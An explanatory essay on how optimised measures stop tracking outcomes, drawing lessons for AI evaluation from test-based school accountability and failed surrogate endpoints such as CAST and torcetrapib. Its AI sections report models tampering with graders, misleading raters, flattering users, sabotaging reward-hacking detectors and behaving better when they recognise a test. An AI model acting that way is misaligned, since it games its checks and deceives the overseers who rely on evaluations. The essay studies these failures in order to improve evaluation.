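# Lessons for AI alignment from teaching to the test and from surrogate endpoints in medicine

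## When the measure being improved is also the evidence of success

Teaching to the test in schools and using surrogate endpoints in drug trials are two long-studied cases of the same problem. In both, people care about an outcome that is hard to observe, such as lasting knowledge or survival, so they use an observable measure in its place, such as a test score or a blood value. They try to improve the measure, then offer its improvement as evidence that the outcome improved too. Often the outcome did improve, but at other times scores rose although pupils had learned little more, or laboratory values improved although patients lived no longer. With one class of heart-rhythm drugs, the measure improved but more patients died.

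AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, now has a similar problem. Developers use ratings to shape a language model's behaviour, then base their argument that the model is safe largely on further observations of its behaviour. Educators and medical researchers have had decades to learn how such arguments fail and which remedies help.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

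The best-known statement of the problem comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating government programmes. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor (Campbell, 2011, a later reprint). Campbell's law therefore predicts that the indicator will become less informative and that the activity itself, such as teaching or policing, will get worse.

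Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. He compared, for example, Chicago's voting statistics with its census figures. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. The two differed in their stakes, meaning the rewards or penalties that depend on a measure. Jobs, money and power had long depended on the vote count, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

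In another case, private contractors in Texarkana gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their fees depended on each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied, correctly, that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test, but most observers were still scandalised. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose that value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching.

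People often treat Goodhart's law and Campbell's law as the same idea. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart (2006) later applied the same wording to the European Central Bank. Goodhart's law is about a statistical relationship, which can fail even if nobody is dishonest, while Campbell's law is about people who respond to stakes, and it covers the harm to their work as well as the harm to the number. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes a similar distinction, connecting Campbell's law most closely with the case in which an agent with its own goals acts on the measure.

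### Schools, drug trials and language models

In test-based school accountability, officials compare a school's standardised test scores with a target, or with its earlier scores, and attach consequences to the result. Nichols and Berliner (2005), in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, listed the stakes in American schools at the time. A pupil could fail to move up a grade or to graduate, a teacher could win a bonus or lose a job, and a school could gain or lose funding or be completely reorganised. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 put this approach into federal law, and when Congress replaced the Act in 2015 it kept the annual tests. Supporters expect the tests to be "both effectors and detectors", in Nichols and Berliner's phrase, with the stakes changing what teachers and pupils do and the scores showing whether the change worked.

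There is a serious case for doing this. Brookings' review *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* accepts much of the criticism of the system by Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational testing. But it also expresses concern that without school-level scores the public would lose sight of how schools serve disadvantaged children, and that some teachers would leave out important material if no test required it.

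Medicine adopted its measures for more practical reasons. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that investigators use in a drug trial in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, gives blood pressure as its standard example in *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Strokes take a long time to accumulate in a trial. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a company can now test a new drug on blood pressure, with fewer patients and in less time. Other outcomes are hard to study because they are rare. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (Esteban, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) describes vaccines that protect newborns from group B streptococcus, a dangerous infection so rare that a conventional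 trial would need a very large number of participants. One late-stage trial is exploring a route to approval that relies on safety and immune responses instead.

Each extra year of a trial can also cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars in expenses and lost exclusive sales, according to the Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Surrogates can shorten trials. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a study of metastatic breast cancer in which patients lived for a median of 21.6 months but the median time before the disease progressed was only 7.1 months, and concludes that a trial of progression needs far less time. The usual saving may be smaller. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* reports a median saving of about 11 months from a retrospective analysis and calls it limited. The FDA routinely accepts surrogates.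 It approved 45 percent of new drugs on a surrogate endpoint between 2010 and 2012, and its public table of acceptable surrogates has more than 200 entries, by the count in FAS's *Confirming Hope*. Some of these approvals rest on weaker evidence, under rules that require the company to confirm the benefit later.

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect its answers to many requests, and people, or other models that follow written guidance, rate the answers or pick the better of two. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings, so that the process can cover far more answers than people could read. The ratings and the rewards derived from them are the training signal. The developer wants a model that behaves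 well where it matters, but a rating measures only how good an answer looked to the rater. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that in most real applications of machine learning, the objective a developer specifies is only a proxy for what the developer intends.

Before release, the developer judges the result mainly by looking at behaviour again. Testers place the model in simulated situations, including some that offer a chance to deceive or do damage, and graders, often other models, score the transcripts. In June 2026 Anthropic assessed the alignment of its Mythos 5 model by comparing it with earlier models on behavioural tests, and also analysed its internal workings. Behaviour can also be evidence of risk. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, after disclosures of incidents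 involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Even if the ratings in training and the scores in the final assessment come from different tests, both reward conduct that looks good to a grader reading a transcript. A habit of looking good to graders would therefore raise both.

### When a higher measure is evidence of a better outcome

A measure is evidence of an outcome only while the things that raise the measure also tend to raise the outcome. The simplest model in Manheim and Garrabrant makes this easy to see. Let *G* be the outcome, *M* the measure, and *X* everything else that affects the measure, so that

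*M* = *G* + *X*.

For a mathematics test, *G* is knowledge of mathematics, and *X* includes luck, practice with the question format and a good guess about which topics the examiners like. If a school's average rises by ten points, *G* may have risen by ten, or *X* may have risen by ten while the pupils' knowledge stayed the same. We can't tell which happened from the average alone.

This matters little when nobody is working on *X*, because *X* then varies more or less at random and much of the variation cancels out across a whole school. A large rise in *M* then probably reflects a rise in *G*. But stakes give people a reason to raise *M* by whatever route takes the least effort. A teacher needs months to teach algebra but only a week or two to teach pupils to recognise six kinds of algebra question.

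A strong correlation in the past is therefore weaker support than it appears. It shows how scores and knowledge were related under the old way of teaching, when few people had reason to focus on raising scores, and that relationship may not hold under a new method designed to raise them. The same problem arises with drugs, even when nobody is trying to game the measure. People with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but a new drug might lower blood pressure while harming the body in a way that blood pressure readings don't show. Even a surrogate validated through extensive testing can mislead in this way. FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* notes that some therapies improved a validated surrogate in one setting and proved useless or harmful in another, usually because of effects that the surrogate does not measure.

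Researchers disagree about how often the link breaks. Maier and colleagues argue that under strong optimisation a severe break is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Blood pressure is a more encouraging case, since its link to stroke has held across a range of drugs that were all developed to lower it. But those drugs work by a limited number of mechanisms, and investigators repeatedly checked the link against actual strokes. A training process that searches an enormous number of possible behaviours for whatever earns the best rating optimises its measure much harder. For many of the outcomes that worry people most, such as successful deception, there is also no equivalent of a stroke count to check the measure against.

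### Whether the subject of the measurement knows about it

A drug's chemistry does not depend on whether anyone is measuring its effects. The people around it know what is being measured, and a company may well choose to develop the compound that moves the surrogate most. But the compound itself is the same in a trial and in a pharmacy, and it cannot work better only on the days when a nurse takes blood. Patients outside the trial may be older or sicker, which is a real difficulty, but investigators can study it by enrolling such patients.

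Teachers know the date of the test, its usual format, and what depends on the result, so they can prepare students specifically for it, as the Texarkana contractors did. Many choose not to, but the possibility still changes what a high score means, because an observer who sees only the score cannot tell which teachers did so.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and it matters when the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. The term leaves open whether models are conscious. In October 2025, Anthropic held back the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for its Claude Haiku 4.5 model because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). The ability is not limited to one company's models. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist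 Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

In a more recent automated audit of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Anthropic models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that readers most need to know whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, which these figures don't show.

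A small experiment bears on that objection. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task that offered a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it). The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from the model noticing one itself. Even so, the direction of the effect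 is worrying, because an evaluator who made the test obvious would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut otherwise.

More trials of the same kind therefore steadily reduce doubt about a drug, but if a teacher or a model can recognise the test, more testing may only give a more precise estimate of how they behave when tested. Training makes this worse for models because the training signal pushes a model towards high scores, as high stakes push a teacher. If a model behaves well only where it detects a grader, and graders see only those cases, its ratings will be high and training will strengthen the habit.

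### The order of the tasks

Anyone producing or judging this kind of evidence first works out how the measure could rise without the outcome improving, because every later check depends on knowing what to look for. They then compare the reported gains with results on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody had reason to prepare for. An audit can expose an inflated gain in one programme, but it gives little assurance about the next one. Evaluators need a record of many interventions to see whether changes in the measure have predicted changes in the outcome.

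Once an institution has diagnosed the problem, it can use one test to hand out rewards and another to report results, as the economist Derek Neal has urged for schools. AI developers face a sharper form of this choice whenever they have a misalignment detector, meaning any test meant to distinguish a model with unwanted aims or habits from one without them. They can train the model against the detector, or they can keep it out of training and use it only to decide which finished model to release. Some errors will get through either way, so somebody has to confirm the benefit after release and withdraw what fails. Where these remedies worked in schools or clinics, they worked under particular conditions, and the last task is to find out whether those conditions hold for a language model.

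## Finding the ways a measure can rise while the outcome does not

The *X* in *M* = *G* + *X* covers very different things, from luck to a forged answer sheet, and each needs a different check. The equation also leaves out some failures, such as a drug that improves the measure but separately harms the patient. Before looking at any results, an evaluator therefore needs a list of the specific ways the measure could improve while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. Medicine has the clearest causal account of how this happens, and education has a good catalogue of what people do when a score matters to them.

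### Causal patterns behind failed surrogates

A measure may predict which patients will die and still be a poor guide to whether a drug will save them. To be a good guide, the drug's effect on the measure has to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than correlation between the measure and the outcome. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described several causal patterns in which this condition fails.

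The measure may not be part of how the disease causes the outcome. Smoking can stain the fingers and cause lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains does not lower the risk of cancer. Similarly, a fatal disease can change a blood value that does no harm itself.

A disease may also cause harm through several causal paths when the measure lies on only one of them. A drug that acts only on that path then helps patients less than we would expect from the measure. This may partly explain the results for zidovudine, an early HIV drug, in the Concorde trial. Investigators followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms for about three years, giving some the drug immediately and others only once symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment slowed the loss of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. But 175 people in the immediate group progressed to AIDS-related illness or death, against 171 in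 the deferred group. Fleming and DeMets call their explanations of such cases speculation, because even after the trials nobody fully understands the causal paths.

A drug can also improve the outcome through a mechanism that the measure doesn't capture. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells swallow microbes but fail to kill them. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore the killing, and they planned a trial too short to measure anything else before redesigning it to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on the killing of bacteria in the laboratory, so the original trial would have led them to discard a good treatment.

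Fleming and DeMets think the most plausible explanation for a failed surrogate is usually that the drug has unanticipated effects unrelated to the disease process. The surrogate does not capture these effects, so if they are harmful, they can cancel or exceed the drug's benefit without making the surrogate look any worse.

Sodium fluoride was a treatment for osteoporosis, the thinning of bone that leads to fractures. In a four-year trial of 202 women, it raised the mineral density of the lower spine by 35 percent. But the women who took it had more new spinal fractures than those on placebo (163 against 136) and three times as many fractures elsewhere (72 against 24). The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. Density is a reasonable guide to the strength of ordinary bone, but fluoride changed the kind of bone that formed.

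### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, extra beats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Irregular rhythms of this kind are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and because the beats signaled a risk of sudden death, it seemed obvious that suppressing them would prevent it. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that many doctors were so sure the drugs worked that they thought a trial against placebo would be unethical.

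The FDA had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for patients whose rhythm disturbances were life-threatening or caused symptoms, but doctors used them much more widely. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other in April 1989. It also describes vigorous marketing that played down the drugs' known ability to cause rhythm disturbances.

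The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial anyway. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before assigning patients to groups, the investigators tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each one to see whether it suppressed the premature beats. Only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80 percent, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 percent, could continue, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Of the 2,309 patients who began this phase, 1,727 passed it. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to either the drug that had suppressed their beats or a matching placebo.

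This selection favored the drugs, because every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the measure. Nobody could blame a bad result on a failure to suppress irregular beats, so the trial tested only whether suppressing them reduced deaths.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). Deaths from rhythm failure and survived cardiac arrests totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. After a safety board independent of the investigators and the manufacturers reviewed the figures in April, the investigators stopped giving the two drugs. When they finished checking the data, they had counted 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

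The investigators had not yet seen clear harm from moricizine, so they kept testing it in a second trial that enrolled sicker patients and allowed a higher dose. They ended that trial early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that moricizine caused excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

Two less well-known findings show why this kind of failure is hard to catch without a controlled trial. Fainting, non-fatal rapid rhythms and other milder events were equally common on the drugs and on placebo, so a doctor watching for them would have had no warning of the deaths. Patients whose beats were easy to suppress went on to have about 40 percent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The patients who responded easily were at lower risk to begin with, but without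 a placebo group, the difference would have looked like strong evidence that suppression saves lives.

The investigators could not say how the drugs killed people, but they knew that the drugs did because they had counted deaths in two groups that differed only in treatment. A list of ways a measure can rise while the outcome does not helps in deciding what to check, but it will often be incomplete. Comparing outcomes directly can reveal a failure that nobody put on the list.

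### How a small harm outweighs a large improvement

Some invented numbers show how little harm it takes. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 untreated heart patients die within ten months, and that premature beats really do cause 10 of those deaths. A drug removes 80 percent of the beats and so prevents 8 deaths. It also triggers a fatal rhythm in 2 percent of the people who take it, which adds 20. The total is then

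30 − 8 + 20 = 42 deaths.

The measure has improved by 80 percent and deaths have risen by 40 percent. Even a perfect drug could prevent only the 10 deaths that the beats cause, but there is no such limit on the number it could cause. This drug's benefit is cancelled if it kills just 8 patients in 1,000, and a small trial would almost certainly miss that. *Surrogate End Points, Health Outcomes, and the Drug-Approval Process* (1999), by Psaty, Weiss and colleagues, reports that trials of cholesterol drugs typically had around 100 patients when the endpoint was a blood value, and several thousand when it was heart attacks and strokes. In a trial of 100 patients, the imaginary drug would cause about two extra deaths, which investigators could easily attribute to chance. The speed and low cost that make surrogates attractive also make the trials bad at finding harm outside the measure.

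The harms of some real treatments have roughly cancelled their benefits. Fleming and DeMets describe a combined analysis of 50 trials of older ways to lower cholesterol, mostly diets, hormones and early drugs. On average, cholesterol fell by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total deaths rose by 1 percent. Someone who counted heart deaths as well as cholesterol would still have called these treatments a success. Other ways of lowering cholesterol can reduce total deaths. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent.

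Psaty and colleagues point out that approving a drug on a surrogate relies on an analogy, that if one drug lowered the measure and prevented disease, a new drug that lowers the measure will prevent disease too. The analogy is safest when the two drugs are very similar, which is also when a new trial would teach least. Even then it can fail, as it did with diuretics, which lower blood pressure by making the body shed salt and water. Low doses reduced coronary heart disease by 28 percent, while high doses, which also lowered blood pressure, reduced it by about 1 percent, with a margin of error that included zero.

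### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib failed in two of these ways. The drug blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles and into low-density ones (LDL). People with high HDL cholesterol and low LDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and some inherited variants that weaken the protein are associated with lower risk, so the drug looked very promising.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in which 15,067 patients received either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72 percent and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25 percent in the patients taking torcetrapib. The trial ended early because 93 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on the statin alone. Heart attacks, strokes and the other cardiovascular events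 in the trial's main outcome were also about a quarter more frequent among patients taking torcetrapib.

The drug showed signs of an effect that did not involve cholesterol. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, also rose. Barter and colleagues nevertheless called the mechanism of the deaths unknown and did not rule out that blocking the protein was itself harmful. Two smaller trials, which used scans of the neck arteries, had also recorded a rise in blood pressure, but their results appeared only after the large trial had closed.

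Three related drugs then allowed researchers to test what would happen without the side effect. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reviews all four drugs. Early studies of evacetrapib and anacetrapib found no effect on blood pressure, and dalcetrapib raised it by only 0.6 mm Hg.

| Drug | Change in HDL cholesterol | Change in other cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events |
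|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | up 72% | LDL down 25% | 6.2% against 5.0% in the comparison group |
| Dalcetrapib | up about 25% | no effect on LDL | 8.3% against 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | up 132% | LDL down 37% as measured, probably nearer 19% | 12.9% against 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib | doubled | non-HDL down 17 mg/dl | reduced by 9% over four years |

The harm largely disappeared, but most of the expected benefit never appeared. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol but did not improve patients' outcomes over about two years. This fits the genetic evidence in Armitage and colleagues that variants that raise HDL without reducing the harmful particles don't lower risk. HDL cholesterol was therefore probably like the stained fingers, a sign of good health that does little to cause it. An evaluator who had found and fixed torcetrapib's blood pressure problem would still have been wrong to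 expect much benefit from raising HDL.

### What teachers do when scores matter

Unlike drugs, which act on a measure through chemistry, teachers act on it through decisions, including some that the policy's designers hoped for. In *Testing for Accountability in K-12* (2006), Koretz and Laura Hamilton, an education researcher then at RAND, describe seven ways teachers respond to testing.

Three of them raise learning. Teachers can teach for more hours, work harder, or teach more effectively. Scores then rise because pupils know more, so a different test of the same subject would also show the gain. Cheating, at the other extreme, raises only the score. Teachers can give out answers in advance, as the Texarkana contractors did, or change wrong answers on the answer sheets afterwards.

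The remaining three may or may not improve the outcome. Teachers can reallocate time towards tested material. Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics, the test draws on the same five each year, and pupils can answer 60 percent of questions on every topic. The teacher moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones, and pupils end up at 75 percent on the tested five and 45 percent on the others. The score has risen by 15 points, while knowledge of the whole course is still 60 percent. Nobody has cheated, and the pupils are better at the tested topics. If the neglected topics had been obsolete, the same shift would have been an improvement. Whether reallocation inflates a score therefore depends on what its users take the score to mean.

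Koretz and Hamilton treat alignment, in which teachers match their lessons to official standards, as a form of reallocation. Many school reformers recommend alignment as a safeguard because they think teaching to the test is fine if the test is good. Alignment protects pupils from wasting time on trivial material, but teachers still have to take the time for these lessons from something else. If what they cut is important and the test omits it, the score will overstate what pupils have gained.

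Coaching is preparation that exploits features of the particular test. If the answers are always whole numbers, pupils can try each multiple-choice option in the equation and never learn to solve it. But some coaching makes a score more accurate. A child who has never seen a separate answer sheet may lose marks for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics, and half an hour of practice fixes that. Further hours mostly raise the score without improving the child's mathematics. Audit tests are the way to measure how much coaching has inflated scores in practice.

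### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify these patterns more abstractly, as four variants of Goodhart's law. Their classification connects the medical patterns with the school ones and includes a route that both lists tend to omit.

That route is selection of lucky results, which they call regressional Goodhart. Whoever picks the highest value of an imperfect measure also picks favourable error. Take *M* = *G* + *X* again, let *G* and *X* be independent and normally distributed, and count both from their averages. The expected outcome for a case that scores *m* is then

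*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*X*)).

If luck contributes as much variance as knowledge, a school that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average in knowledge. A company that develops whichever of twenty compounds did best in small trials should likewise expect it to work less well than it did in those trials. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since an evaluator who knows the size of the error can use the formula to discount the score. Discounting corrects the estimate for the chosen school or compound, but it can't identify which one was really the best.

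Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a measure pushes a system into conditions where the measure's old relationship to the outcome no longer holds. Fluoride-treated bone is a likely example. This variant is harder to anticipate because the data that established the relationship contain too few cases from the new conditions, if any, to estimate the error there.

In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples from teaching. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills changes one of the causes of the correlation between scores on two tests, so that correlation is likely to fall. A teacher who alters the grades makes them useless as evidence of learning. Raising HDL cholesterol with a drug is also causal Goodhart if HDL and healthy arteries are correlated mainly because they share a cause.

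Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Teachers who cheat for a bonus are in the same position as the breeders.

A drug's own harmful effects, the pattern that most worried Fleming and DeMets, fit this scheme least well. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for outcomes with causes that the measure misses, but they treat these mainly as an additional source of error in the measure. In medicine, drugs' harmful effects have killed people while the measure changed as intended. An evaluator who worked only from the four variants could check only whether the measure was still accurate and never ask what else the intervention had done.

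### The same routes in language models

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this in a controlled experiment. The researchers used a large "gold" model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models. The predicted score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers also explain how a causal failure could arise. If informative answers tend to be long, the smaller model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then makes answers longer but no better. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose. They warned that their results might not hold for stronger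 models.

Stronger models soon did interfere with their own scoring. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer the grader had already computed, and returned that. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether such conduct matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so it probably hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

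o3 is an old model by now, but the tendency has outlasted it. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 still took the tempting shortcut in many ordinary runs, though less often than its predecessor.

Answers that please raters without being right are harder to detect than a tampered grader, because no single line of code reveals them. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on ratings and then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made people more likely to approve an answer but did not make the answers more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percent on questions about a long text and 18 percent on programming problems. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead, they had become better at defending wrong answers and at writing faulty programs whose errors were hard to spot.

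The same thing happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a limited test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and released the update. Users' approval was part of both the training signal and the evidence for release, so that evidence could hardly correct errors in the training signal.

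Training can also do harm outside the measure, as torcetrapib did. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in tests unrelated to programming scores. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Further training on chat-style conversations restored good behaviour in similar conversations, but much of the bad behaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent. Because the researchers planted the knowledge of the cheats, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by itself. But an evaluator who looks only for inflated programming scores could miss the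 more serious damage.

### Which routes need a subject that understands the test

Most of these routes don't require any understanding from the model, because training strengthens whatever happened to earn reward. If a program that quits early passes a badly written check, training will make such programs more common, even if the model has no concept of a check. A teacher, by contrast, has to know what the test covers in order to drop the other topics. Training is therefore more like a company's search for compounds that lower blood pressure than like a teacher's plan, although it can produce something very similar to coaching.

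| Route | In medicine | In schools | In language models | Must the subject understand the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection picks up lucky error | The best of many compounds in small trials | The top school in a single year | The best-rated of many answers | No |
| Something that merely goes with the outcome improves | HDL cholesterol | Test-taking skill | Length and a confident tone | No |
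| Only the measured part improves | Possibly CD4 cells on zidovudine | Time moved to tested topics | Gains only on tasks that graders can check | Teachers yes, models no |
| Harm falls outside the measure | Torcetrapib, encainide | Neglect of untested subjects | Cheating that spreads into sabotage | No |
| The subject alters the score itself | None | Corrected answer sheets | Interference with the grader | Usually |
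| The subject behaves well only when tested | None | A special lesson for the inspector | Evaluation awareness | Yes |

Medical methods are a good starting point for finding the routes that need no understanding. An evaluator can count outcomes that the training did not target, compare the trained model with an untrained control, and run enough cases to detect a rare harm. The main difficulties are cost and finding an outcome to count.

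A drug cannot interfere with its grader or behave well only during tests, so schools are the better guide to these problems. Based on the METR figures, one practical step is to check how much the model could see or infer about its own scoring. The score of a model that can read the grader's code deserves about as much trust as the results of a class whose teacher had the test paper a week early.

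## Checking gains against a test nobody prepared for

To estimate how much of a rise in scores on a high-stakes test is real, education researchers compare it with the rise over the same years on an audit test, usually one with no stakes attached. If scores rose more on the high-stakes test, the researchers try to rule out other explanations, such as a change in which pupils took each test. The remaining difference is their estimate of score inflation, the part of a rise in the measure that exceeds the rise in the outcome.

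The arithmetic extends the earlier equation. Let *M* = *G* + *X* be the score on the test with stakes and *A* = *G* + *Y* the score on the audit test, on the same scale. *G* is still knowledge of the subject, and *Y*, like *X*, is everything else that affects the score. Writing Δ for the change over time,

Δ*M* − Δ*A* = Δ*X* − Δ*Y*.

*G* drops out, so nobody has to observe it. If nothing has systematically changed *Y*, the difference between the two gains estimates the inflation. Suppose a state's average rises by 10 points on its own test and by 4 on the audit test. Then about 4 points of the gain are probably learning and about 6 are inflation. This estimate is valid only if both tests measure the same knowledge and only changes in knowledge have affected the audit score. Most disputes about audit studies concern one of those assumptions.

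### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) audited a large, poor urban school district in the United States in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They promised not to name the district. Another district had pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

Until the spring of 1986 the district gave its third-grade pupils a commercial multiple-choice test. It then switched to a different commercial test with much the same format and published each school's median score. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. By then teachers no longer had good reason to prepare pupils for it.

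The table gives the median school's score as a grade equivalent. A score of 3.7 is typical of American pupils in the seventh month of third grade, about when the district tested, and a difference of 0.1 is roughly a month of schooling.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | Current test, 1990 | Old test given again, 1990 | The same results on newer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 | 3.7 |
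| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | Slightly above the current test |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | About two months below the current test |

In mathematics the median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced the new test, then rose back to 4.3. On the old test, however, pupils were about four months behind the pupils of 1986, even though the published figures looked like a recovery from a bad year.

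Preparation for the old test had probably inflated the 1986 scores, so that drop doesn't show that pupils knew less mathematics in 1990. Comparing the two tests in 1990 is more informative. Publishers convert raw scores into grade equivalents using a national sample of pupils, and the old test's sample was drawn seven years before the current test's. Koretz and colleagues therefore rescored the old test with newer norms, which lowered its median to about 3.7, six months below the current test's. Among pupils who took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the current test and 16 percentile points lower on the old one.

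The gap also varied widely between schools. In five of the 36 schools, the median was at least a year lower on the old test, and in one it was more than three years lower. The current test's scale stretches high scores, which may exaggerate the largest gaps. Even so, a parent who used the published medians to choose between schools could have chosen badly.

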